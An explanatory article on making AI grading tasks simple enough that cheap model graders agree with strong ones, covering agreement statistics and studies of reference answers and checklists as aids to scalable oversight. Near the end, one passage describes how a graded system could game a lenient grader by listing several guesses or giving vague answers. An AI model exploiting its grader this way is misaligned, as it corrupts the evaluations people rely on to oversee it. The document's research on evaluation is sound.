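# Making oversight tasks easy enough that weak graders agree with strong ones

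## What does it mean to simplify a grading task, and how is agreement measured?

Developers and researchers increasingly use AI models to grade the output of other AI models. A grader, whether a model or a person, reads an output and gives it a verdict or a score. These grades are used to rank systems, identify unsafe answers, and set the rewards a model receives in training. Capable graders are expensive, and human experts are even more expensive. For the most capable AI systems, a grader stronger than the system may not exist. One way to address this is to simplify the grading task until a weak grader, meaning a cheaper or less capable one, reaches the same verdict a strong grader would have reached. The idea comes partly from scalable oversight, the study of how limited overseers can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

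### One answer, four ways to grade it

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why Earth has seasons. The chatbot replies that Earth's axis tilts by about 23.5 degrees, so each hemisphere leans toward the Sun for part of the year and gets more direct light and longer days. It adds that Earth is closest to the Sun in July, which makes the northern summer hotter. The addition is false, since Earth is closest to the Sun in early January.

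A grader who has to give this reply an overall score from 1 to 10 must do four things. It must know the right answer to catch the error about July. It must recognize that the tilt is central and that the exact figure of 23.5 degrees matters little. It must apply each standard, for example by deciding whether the remark about leaning hemispheres adequately explains why north and south have opposite seasons. Finally, it must weigh the results, and a correct explanation with a false addition could fairly earn a 5 or an 8. Two graders can disagree at any of these steps, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

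If the grader also has a reference answer, or key, that reads "the tilt of Earth's axis", the task is reduced to semantic matching, which means deciding whether two texts say the same thing in different words. Whoever wrote the key has already supplied the knowledge and decided what matters, and the grader has nothing to weigh because the verdict is yes or no. The reply passes despite its error about distance, because the key doesn't mention distance.

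With a five-item checklist, graders might check whether the reply names axial tilt as the cause, mentions more direct sunlight, mentions longer days, states that the hemispheres have opposite seasons, and avoids using distance from the Sun to explain summer heat. The reply earns three clear passes and one clear fail. Graders could disagree about the item on opposite seasons, which the reply implies but doesn't state. The checklist's author has already decided what to look for, and an aggregation rule (here, a simple count) weighs the results. How much graders still need to know depends on the wording. They need almost no knowledge of the subject to check "names axial tilt" but all the relevant knowledge to check "explains the cause correctly."

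The last form starts with claim extraction, which rewrites a text as separate statements that a grader can check one at a time. The reply yields six claims: the axis tilts by about 23.5 degrees, each hemisphere leans toward the Sun for part of the year, that hemisphere gets more direct light, it gets longer days, Earth is closest to the Sun in July, and this closeness makes the northern summer hotter. The first four are true. The grader no longer has to decide which parts to check or how to weigh them, because the score is the share of claims that are true. But the grader still has to know, or look up, when Earth is closest to the Sun. Omissions also don't lower the score, so a reply that gave only the correct tilt would score 100%.

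| Form of grading | Know the right answer | Notice what matters | Apply each standard | Weigh the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Grader | Grader | Grader | Grader |
| Match to a reference answer | Author of the key | Author of the key | Grader | Not needed |
| Checklist | Depends on the wording | Author of the list | Grader, item by item | Aggregation rule |
| Check of each claim | Grader, or a search | Partly removed; omissions stay hidden | Grader, claim by claim | Aggregation rule |

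In every row, the grader still has to apply the standard. The case for using weak graders depends on the hope that this job is easy once the other jobs are removed.

### Writing the standard once

Someone still has to do the other jobs in advance, usually an expert or a strong model. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had a frontier model read the published documents of Taiwanese national examinations once and extract each question with its rubric, the written standard for grading it. Cheaper models then did all the repeated grading. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, experts wrote the rubrics and models marked whether each criterion was present.

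The arrangement is attractive because a standard only has to be written once but must be applied to every criterion, answer and new system. Training adds to the grading work, since a grader may have to score new answers throughout. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a grader built on a model with 1.7 billion parameters with one built on a model with 8 billion. The larger grader took 10.7 times as long to grade, and the model trained against it ended with a slightly lower rubric score (0.594, compared with 0.643 for the model trained against the smaller grader).

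The differences in cost can be much larger. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities over the permitted answers and writes no text. Jev graded 5,003 pairings of an answer with a criterion for about six cents. Three language models, all from their makers' cheaper tiers, cost 29, 66 and 325 times as much on the same material. Jev was significantly less accurate than them in only 4 of 27 comparisons, although 11 were inconclusive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that a model with one undivided rubric cost less than a thousandth as much as nonexpert human graders and was at least as accurate in several cases.

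### Agreement on verdicts

To find out whether a simplification has worked, researchers have both graders mark the same answers and compare the results. The plainest measure is percentage agreement:

percentage agreement = 100 × (number of identical verdicts) / (number of verdicts compared)

Its weakness is that some agreement comes free. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa subtracts this expected overlap and rescales what is left:

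kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each grader gives each verdict. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it is the product of the two graders' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can carry out the next step of a real research project, and scores each delivery against a checklist. Two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, graded the same deliveries, which produced 9,874 paired verdicts. Neither model is a strong grader, so the comparison illustrates how kappa works but doesn't show whether weak models agree with strong ones.

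| | Qwen: pass | Qwen: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: pass | 8,043 | 67 | 8,110 |
| DeepSeek: fail | 648 | 1,116 | 1,764 |
| Total | 8,691 | 1,183 | 9,874 |

The graders agree on 8,043 + 1,116 = 9,159 verdicts, or 92.76%. DeepSeek passes 82.1% of items and Qwen 88.0%, so by chance both would pass an item 72.3% of the time and both would fail it 2.1% of the time (17.9% × 12.0%). Chance agreement is therefore 74.4%, and kappa is (0.9276 − 0.7443) / (1 − 0.7443) = 0.717. This means the graders achieved a little under three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is respectable but much less impressive than 93% raw agreement.

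Qwen is also the more lenient grader. Of the 715 items on which the two graders disagree, Qwen passed 648 that DeepSeek failed. One-sided disagreement like this is easier to correct than scattered disagreement, provided trusted labels show which grader is wrong. The two graders also agree much better about good work than about bad work. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers by Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), describes a measure called specific agreement, which is calculated separately for passes and fails. For fails, it is twice the number of items that both graders failed, divided by the sum of their separate fail counts. On the ARE-bench table that gives 2 × 1,116 / (1,764 + 1,183), or 76%, compared with 96% for passes. The figure for fails matters more when a checklist is used to catch faulty work.

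Kappa also has a weakness when one verdict dominates, since it can be near zero even if graders almost always agree. If two graders each fail exactly one of 100 answers, but not the same one, they agree on 98%. Chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is slightly below zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case, in which models graded the same chatbot responses in six languages. When judging whether responses to requests for advice in a regulated field were refusals, one model gave matching verdicts across languages 99.89% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure related to kappa, was 0.00 because there were almost no refusals. The high agreement is therefore not evidence that the model can recognise a refusal.

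No fixed value of kappa counts as good on every task. It is more useful to compare a grader's kappa with the kappa that two strong graders reach with each other on the same items. In *PRBench*, two experts reached 0.589. Average kappa with the experts was 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. *PRBench* uses o4-mini because it cost less to run.

### Agreement on scores and rankings

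When grades are numbers, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers and not from the graders. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For grading, that becomes:

ICC = (variance between answers) / (variance between answers + variance between graders + leftover variance)

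Nobody can observe these variances directly, so researchers estimate them from a table of scores. For n answers and k graders, the version that Lin used is:

ICC(2,1) = (MSA − MSE) / (MSA + (k − 1) × MSE + (k/n) × (MSG − MSE))

Here MSA, MSG and MSE are the mean squares for answers, graders and leftover error, three quantities from a standard analysis of variance.

Because the variance between answers is in the numerator, the ICC depends on which answers the graders happen to see. Take two graders and two invented batches of four answers:

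| Batch | Grader | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied answers | A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0.91 |
| | B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | |
| Similar answers | A | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 0.00 |
| | B | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | |

In both batches, the graders differ by exactly one point on every answer, MSE is 0.67, and MSG is 0. Among the varied answers, MSA is 11.33, much larger than MSE. Among the similar answers, MSA is also 0.67, equal to MSE, so the ICC drops to zero even though the graders are no further apart than before.

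Lin encountered this problem with real examination questions. On six questions whose sources published no rubric, six graders had an ICC of 0.466, against 0.94 or more on the other groups of questions. The ICC was low because the spread between answers was only about a fifth of its usual size. The graders did not disagree more without a rubric, since the gap between the highest and lowest grade for the same answer averaged 0.080 of full marks, slightly less than in the two groups with the most detailed rubrics.

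Other reliability statistics behave the same way. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a grader that makes errors on 4.72% of checklist items and computed KR-20, a coefficient for how consistently a checklist's items separate better answers from worse ones. Zhu moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality. A reported coefficient therefore means little unless the spread in answer quality is reported too.

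Grading is often meant to rank systems, and researchers then use rank correlation, which compares only the order each grader gives. Spearman's version correlates the two sets of ranks. Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs of systems that both graders order the same way, subtracts the number they order oppositely, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both measures range from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones.

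Rank correlation doesn't measure whether one grader is stricter than another. If grader A gives four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and grader B gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10, their rank correlation is a perfect 1, yet with a pass mark of 5 they disagree about the second answer. The ICC(2,1) for these scores is only 0.77, because it is lower when one grader's scores are consistently higher. For this reason, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the ICC where the actual scores matter, and *Judge's Verdict* (2025) follows its correlation test with kappa. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, adds the average absolute deviation in grade points and a separate kappa for the pass-or-fail decision.

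Graders can also rank systems identically and still disagree sharply about individual items.

| System | Passes from grader A | Passes from grader B | Identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Y | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Z | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The two graders agree on 15 of 30 verdicts. They would be expected to agree on 15 by chance, so kappa is zero. Both still rank X above Y above Z, because disagreements in one direction largely cancel those in the other when each system's passes are added up.

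Errors do not cancel out if they favour one system. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) found both outcomes in 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of only 0.27 with the human votes, but its ranking of nine systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 0.05 and 0.22. Luna strongly favoured systems made by Anthropic compared with the voters, and averaging over more contests does not remove that preference. A cheap grader may therefore rank systems well but be too unreliable to decide whether a particular answer is acceptable, and a low kappa alone does not show whether its ranking is accurate.

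### Reliability and validity

All these measures compare one set of grades with another. When the grades come from two graders, or from repeated runs of one, the measures describe reliability, which is how consistent the verdicts are. They don't describe validity, which is how well a verdict measures what it is meant to measure. If a weak grader and a strong grader both believe that Earth is closest to the Sun in July, they will agree about the chatbot's reply and both be wrong. For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that graders should be chosen by their accuracy against the truth rather than by kappa, which measures consistency with another source of labels.

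The ARE-bench table has the same limit. It shows that Qwen is more lenient than DeepSeek, but not whether Qwen is too generous or DeepSeek too harsh. Lin, Ren and colleagues name independent human labels as the next step. Zhu could settle such a question, having constructed 210 short answers with a known set of checklist items in each. Claude Haiku 4.5 was too lenient on this gold set (a sample with trusted labels), accepting 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejecting 0.1% of those that were present.

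A grader can be very consistent and still miss what it is supposed to detect, so a test of consistency alone can rate a poor grader highly. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. A verdict should change when an edit alters what is being claimed, for example by deleting a hedge, but not when it alters only the style. With the graders set to comparable levels of consistency, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the stylistic edits but changed after only 31.9% of the substantive ones.

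Validity also depends on whose judgment the grade is meant to reproduce. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings of the same summaries by experts and by crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Each panel's combined ratings were reliable, so noise does not explain the gap, and the two groups were evidently rewarding different qualities.

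## Does a reference answer remove the need for a strong grader?

A reference answer largely removes the need for a strong grader when a question has one settled answer. In several recent experiments, small models that could see a reference answer graded about as well as models many times their size, and sometimes nearly as well as people. When one researcher took the reference answer away, cheap graders became less reliable and more lenient, and they were most reliable on questions they could answer themselves.

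### What a matching grader has to do

A question in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles in volume during a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference answer is zero. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a response from the model Gemma 3 27B that gives 2.89 joules per kelvin. The arithmetic is correct for the gas alone, since 0.5 moles × 8.314 × ln 2 is about 2.88. But the total includes the surroundings, which lose exactly as much entropy as the gas gains in a reversible process. A grader with the reference answer only has to see that 2.89 is not zero, while a grader without it has to notice that the response left out the surroundings. If it only checked the arithmetic, it would pass the response.

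Chandak and colleagues call this procedure answer matching. The grader receives the question, the reference answer and the response. Its instructions are to ignore whether the response is correct and decide only whether it matches the reference. To match, the response must contain at least as much information as the reference. It may use other words or be more specific, such as "Labrador" where the reference says "dog", and a number may differ from the reference by less than 1%. The grader can reason step by step before it outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. It needs the question because context can decide whether two texts mean the same thing. For example, "the capital" and "Madrid" match if the question is about Spain but not if it is about France.

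Judging without a key is harder because it is often close to answering the question. The same researchers measured this by asking models to judge each option of a multiple-choice question separately. A model succeeded only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. On MMLU-Pro and on MATH, a set of competition problems, models did this about as well as they answered the same questions with no options to choose from. Smaller models found the judging harder. But a matching grader can mark a question that it couldn't answer. It has to recognize paraphrases, convert units and keep track of what the question asked, which takes reading skill more than subject knowledge.

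Matching an answer to a reference can be harder than checking the answer directly. If a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, a grader can just look for a loop. Deciding whether the network is the same as the one in the key, with its points rearranged, can be much harder, and a different network with a loop would be just as correct. Comparing two proofs of the same theorem can also take expertise.

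### Small graders with a key

Chandak and colleagues first tested matching on the hardest problems in MATH, where a program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions could supply the true verdicts. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement like Cohen's kappa but calculates it from the two graders' average pass rate.

| Grader | Parameters | Saw the reference answer? | Agreement with true verdicts (Scott's pi) |
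|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | Yes | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | Yes | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | No | 0.72 |

DeepSeek-V3 has almost 400 times as many parameters as the small Qwen3 model, but the two graders were only 0.01 apart when both had the answer key. Without the key, DeepSeek-V3 dropped by 0.26.

A program can already match mathematical answers, so answers in ordinary language are a more useful test. The researchers took questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options. Four models answered in their own words, and two of the researchers independently marked about 800 responses from each benchmark. They kept only the questions that had a single correct answer and that both considered specific enough to answer without options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from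 GPQA-Diamond.

On these questions Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model run with extended reasoning switched off, agreed with a human marker almost as closely as the two humans agreed with each other. Larger DeepSeek and Llama models fell within the range of human disagreement. Graders without the key did worse, including large ones. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded without it, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct. Using Qwen3-4B instead of DeepSeek-V3 to match answers to the key changed the ranking of the tested models slightly, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

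The human markers also relied on the key, because many of the questions required expertise they didn't have. The result therefore shows that a small model can compare an answer with a key about as well as a careful person can, but it doesn't independently confirm that the answers were right.

*No Free Labels* (2025), by Krumdick and colleagues, found that small models with a reference answer graded business and finance questions better than larger models without one, according to a summary by Chandak and colleagues. This is good evidence that a reference answer helps, but it doesn't show whether a large grader would do better than a small one if both had the answer. To find out, researchers have to give both graders the reference answer and vary only their size.

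Saparina and Lapata (2025) compared two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, while choosing a grader for the experiments in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. Each model checked responses against lists of accepted answers. The models' accuracy differed by 1.4% on average across several sets of questions. The smaller model was usually stricter and tended to reject correct answers with less obvious wording. The tests were preliminary, and the paper gives few details.

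*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) provides a larger comparison. The benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the awards a film won. A program splits the response into items and pairs each with the reference item that shares the most words with it. The grader then marks one pair at a time as correct or incorrect, so it always sees the relevant part of the reference answer. The final score, F1, combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of reference items the response includes.

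The usual grader has 120 billion parameters. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran rescored all of Claude Opus 4.6's answers with graders of 27, 9 and 4 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smaller graders' scores differed from the large grader's by only 0.022 to 0.024 on average. Rank correlations with the large grader were between 0.966 and 0.973, and the smallest grader's was 0.972. The smallest grader agreed this closely even though it knew much less than the model it was grading. When it answered the questions itself, without extended reasoning, it scored 5.1%, compared with 34.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

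Part of this agreement comes from the set-up. The program applies the same penalties for missing and extra items whichever model grades. Most items are also short names, dates or titles, which are easy to compare. A simple rule that counted shared words agreed with human markers on 89.3% of items, while the 120-billion-parameter grader agreed on 92.8% (kappa 0.793). The researchers didn't check the smaller graders against human markers.

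Very small graders do worse even with a reference answer. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each grader saw the question, the reference answer and a full response, and decided whether the response was correct. A program determined the true verdicts by comparing final answers. The graders either had to reply within 10 tokens (short pieces of text) or could reason at length first. The effect of size is clearest in the Qwen3 family, where each figure is based on 64,824 verdicts.

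| Qwen3 grader | Accuracy, immediate verdict | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| 4 billion | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| 8 billion | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| 14 billion | 89.5% | 87.9% |

Accuracy rises steeply up to about 4 billion parameters and then levels off. The best grader, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, reached 89.6%. Laddha and colleagues didn't test larger models on these questions, so we can't tell whether a frontier model would do better.

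Accuracy depended on more than size. The older Qwen2.5-7B was right only 77.5% of the time when it gave immediate verdicts, which is worse than the newer Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen2.5-7B graded 95.9% of mathematical answers correctly but only 58.7% of answers to general reasoning questions, which test things like common sense. Grading these should take little common sense when the grader can see the reference answer. Perhaps some graders judge the response on its merits and ignore the reference answer, or fail to identify the response's final answer. Reasoning before giving a verdict can help a great deal in such cases. On one set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

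In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) also compared graders of several sizes, but without an answer key. The graders had to decide whether a scientific paper supports a reviewer's claim about it. Even with the paper's full text, the best grader, Qwen3-8B, chose the correct one of four labels for 37.7% of 300 hand-labeled claims, and it tends to overuse "partially supported", which was also the most common correct label in this set. A grader that has the source document but no key still has to find the relevant evidence and work out what it shows.

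In a separate part of the project, GPT-5-mini did have a key, which was a list of reference claims. It decided whether claims extracted from reviews expressed the same point as those reference claims. A human checker agreed with it on 134 of 150 pairs, or 89.3%. Yes-or-no matching is easier than choosing among four labels, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues used only one model for the matching, so their benchmark doesn't show how a grader's size affects its use of a key.

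### Taking the key away

Lin's exam-grading experiment shows in the most detail what a key contributes, because the same graders marked the same answers with and without it. It used 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations, in eight subjects including Chinese, mathematics, physics and civics. Some questions asked for short answers, others for essays or drawings, which the models described in words. For most questions, the rubric consisted of the examiners' published official answer, their published criteria with defined levels of achievement, or both. For five questions, the examiners had published neither, so the graders had to rely on their own judgment.

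Lin used two models from the cheaper tiers, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Each ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before replying. Each of these six versions answered the questions, then graded all six sets of answers three times. The graders also marked two artificial answer sheets, one blank and one filled with the official answers. In total they gave 3,456 grades.

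The artificial sheets were a rough check on validity. The blank sheet received zero in all 432 gradings. The official answers, available for 16 of the questions, averaged 99.0% of full marks. The graders could therefore recognize both extremes, but this doesn't show that they graded the answers in between correctly.

For the answers that models had written, Lin then divided the variance in scores according to its source:

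| Source of the variation | Share of score variance |
|---|---|
| Which answer the grader was marking | 95.6% |
| Which grader marked it (overall strictness) | 0.2% |
| Particular graders favoring particular answers | 4.3% |

The 0.2% means that no grader was noticeably stricter than the rest. The graders' disagreements were about individual answers. The 95.6% makes their agreement look somewhat better than it was, since it includes differences in difficulty between questions as well as differences in quality between answers to the same question. Lin also calculated these shares from the average of three gradings, which removes some noise. For a single grading, the six graders had an ICC of 0.922, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.815 to 0.966.

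More reasoning effort improved one model's answers but had little effect on grading. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers improved from 79.0% to 93.4% of full marks as its effort rose from low to high, while Claude Sonnet 5's didn't improve. When the same models were grading, more effort changed the average score by at most 0.6 percentage points, though it did make them more consistent when they marked the same answer again.

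As a check, six frontier graders (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each at three levels of effort) marked every answer once with the full rubric. Their scores differed from the cheap graders' consensus by 3.0 to 3.9 percentage points on average. The cheap graders differed from their own group's consensus by 2.3 to 4.2 points, so the frontier graders were about as close to the group as the cheap graders were to each other's consensus. The two most expensive graders had an ICC of 0.813 with each other, compared with 0.913 for the two cheapest. With so few questions, that gap isn't good evidence that the expensive graders were worse, but there is no sign that they were better.

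The rubric may also have protected against two common biases, since model graders often give higher scores to longer answers and to answers from their own model family. One family's answers were about 2.3 times as long as the other's, yet the average scores were almost equal, at 87.5% and 86.8%. Neither family's graders clearly favored their own family's answers, but with only one model from each family, this can't rule out such a bias elsewhere.

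To find out which part of the rubric mattered, Lin took the 12 questions with the most detailed scoring guidance and had the six cheap graders mark all the answers again, first with only the official answer to guide them and then with no guidance. The last column below shows how far apart the graders scored the different writers' answers on the five questions where the writers' scores had differed appreciably.

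| What the rubric contained | ICC | Typical spread between writers, compared with the full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 68% |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference. Scores rose by 1.6 percentage points, and the average gap between the highest and lowest grade for the same answer widened from 12.2 to 14.5 points. The criteria therefore seem to have made grading slightly more consistent, but nearly all of the consistency came from the official answer.

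Removing the official answer as well had much larger effects. Scores rose by 7.4 percentage points, and the sheet of official answers, which had received almost full marks, dropped to 95.7%. Reasoning effort also began to matter. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna's grades were 14.3 points away from the consensus the graders had reached with the full rubric, and at high effort they were 11.4 points away.

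The damage varied greatly between questions. The spread between writers was 108% of its earlier value on a mathematics question and 102% on one civics question, but it fell to between 30% and 36% on questions whose answers the graders could check only against the key. The likely explanation is that a grader that can solve a problem works out its own answer and compares the response with that, much as it did with the key. Other capable graders reach the same answer, so they continue to agree.

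This doesn't work when the official answer depends on a fact the grader doesn't know, or on the examiners' choice of which reasonable points should earn marks. The grader can then judge only whether the response is plausible. Competent models nearly always write plausible responses, so good and bad answers get similar and rather generous marks. That would explain both the higher scores and the narrower spread. It also means that a key matters most on questions the grader couldn't have answered itself. This is a problem for overseeing very capable systems, because nobody may have a key to those questions.

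This part of the experiment was small. The spread figures come from five questions, and each answer was graded only once under each condition. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, so removing the criteria left the graders with nothing to grade those against. The frontier graders weren't included in this part, so the results show that these cheap graders needed the key, but not how well a stronger grader would have done without it.

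No human marked any of the answers in the experiment, so we know that the graders agreed with one another and recognized the official answers, but not that an examiner would have given the same marks. The two "cheap" models are also cheap only compared with the frontier models. They are far more capable than the 4-billion-parameter graders in *ListQA* and *SLMJURY*, and Lin leaves open how weak a grader can be and still apply a detailed rubric.

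The graders scored all six writers' essays within 4 percentage points of one another, whether they had a 26-level rubric or no guidance. The essays may have been about equally good, or the graders may have been unable to tell good prose from better prose. Only human markers could settle this. High agreement on essays therefore doesn't show that a weak grader can judge them.

### Answers that are hard to match

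Matching answers to a reference was much less dependable a few years ago. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), 11 language models graded answers to 400 trivia questions with the reference answers in view. Human markers agreed almost perfectly, with an average Scott's pi of 0.96 against their majority verdict. The best models reached 0.88 and Mistral 7B only 0.66. Some models accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as correct, and some rejected answers copied word for word from the reference.

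The strong results for small graders from 2025 and 2026 come from different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But Chandak and colleagues included Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, among their graders and found that older models like it were poor at matching, so easier questions don't fully explain the improvement. Several kinds of answer still cause trouble.

An underspecified answer is correct but leaves out something the key requires. For example, a model asked to name the five Tudor monarchs might reply "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without saying which Edward, Mary or Elizabeth it means. Thakur and colleagues counted such answers as wrong. As a grader, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of underspecified ones. The more recent matching prompt deals with this by requiring the response to cover everything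 in the key.

It is less clear how well graders follow that rule in difficult cases. Chandak and colleagues removed questions too vague to have one clear answer, which are the ones where people are most likely to disagree about how much detail is enough. They discarded more than half the material, including much of the law, history and psychology. Near-human agreement on the remaining questions may not carry over to the ones they removed.

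If the key contains only one of several correct answers, even a grader that matches responses to the key perfectly will reject the others. Saparina and Lapata give the example of a passage about the history of Silesia, which mentions that Bohemia once ruled it. The next question is "What other state ruled it?" Greater Moravia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire are all correct. They give the grader every accepted answer, and it reports what share of those answers the response covers and what share of the response's own answers are correct.

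This works when someone can list the accepted answers, as in the conversational test, where no ambiguous question had more than four. Nobody can list every good translation, summary or computer program, so graders of such work need a checklist or some other standard. Even a list that looks complete can contain mistakes, and a grader that follows it faithfully will repeat them.

**Partly correct answers.** A single verdict of match or no match also doesn't show how much of an answer is right. The film *All Quiet on the Western Front* won four Academy Awards, and one model in *ListQA* named all four but added a fifth that the film didn't win. Graded item by item, four of the answer's five items are correct and no award is missing, for an F1 score of 0.89. Graded as a whole, the answer could pass because it covers everything in the key, or fail because it contains an error.

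Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that grades given to whole lists at once agreed poorly with human grades. They argue that a grader who sees the full list tends to accept it when most of the items look plausible. Grading each item separately does not fully solve this problem, because an item can be partly right. Agreement with human scores was slightly lower when each item had several parts, such as an award, its recipient and the result (a correlation of 0.942), than when each item was a single name (0.974).

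A system could also exploit a grader that ignores additions by listing several possible answers, so that one is more likely to match, or by giving an answer vague enough for the grader to accept. Chandak and colleagues mention this risk but didn't test it, and they suggest that stronger matching graders may be needed where systems have an incentive to cheat. Counting every unmatched item as an error, as *ListQA* does, at least penalizes long lists of guesses.

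In 2024, most graders leaned toward passing an answer when they were unsure. Thakur and colleagues estimated that, when not applying the standard properly, Llama 2 70B would choose "correct" 99% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 69% of the time. Newer graders with a reference answer don't all lean this way. The small Qwen3 model that Saparina and Lapata tested was too strict, and the large *ListQA* grader gave all three models in the comparison slightly lower scores than human markers did.

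A weaker grader can still lose accuracy when the prompt tells it to be lenient or strict. When Laddha and colleagues told graders to be lenient, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, while that of Qwen3-14B fell by only 0.1 points. Telling Phi-4-mini to be strict reduced its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned before answering. Two small graders can therefore look equally good under a neutral prompt but respond very differently to a small change in it.

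Skill at matching answers to a reference also doesn't guarantee skill at other kinds of grading. Phi-4 was the most accurate of the 16 graders in *SLMJURY* when it had a reference answer, but it came ninth when the graders rated the overall quality of conversations on a five-point scale. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with those of two much larger models, though the larger models' scores aren't ground truth either. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of the same model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 0.57, even though it was slightly less accurate than Phi-4 with a reference answer.

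## Do checklists help weak graders with open-ended work?

A checklist usually replaces a reference answer when many different responses would be good. It helps weak graders most when it lists what a good response to the specific request contains. Checklists of general qualities, such as accuracy or depth, have often failed to improve grading or have made it worse. Even with a good checklist, small graders have been much better at ranking systems than at judging single responses.

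### Where small graders go wrong

Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *RocketEval*, began by asking why small models grade open-ended work badly. They had five models score responses to requests from WildBench, a set of 1,024 requests from real users, on a scale of 1 to 10. Each model scored in three ways: immediately, after writing its own analysis, or after reading an analysis by GPT-4o. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons between pairs of responses. Each comparison is a win, a loss or a tie, so a grader guessing at random would agree with another about a third of the time.

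| Grader | Agreement with GPT-4o, using own analysis | Agreement with GPT-4o, using GPT-4o's analysis | Agreement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using own analysis | Agreement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using GPT-4o's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 36.4% | 70.3% | 36.4% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 45.0% | 76.6% | 45.3% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 74.0% | 49.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 59.3% | 74.9% | 62.0% | 63.4% |
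| Qwen2-72B | 61.4% | 74.0% | 62.3% | 62.9% |

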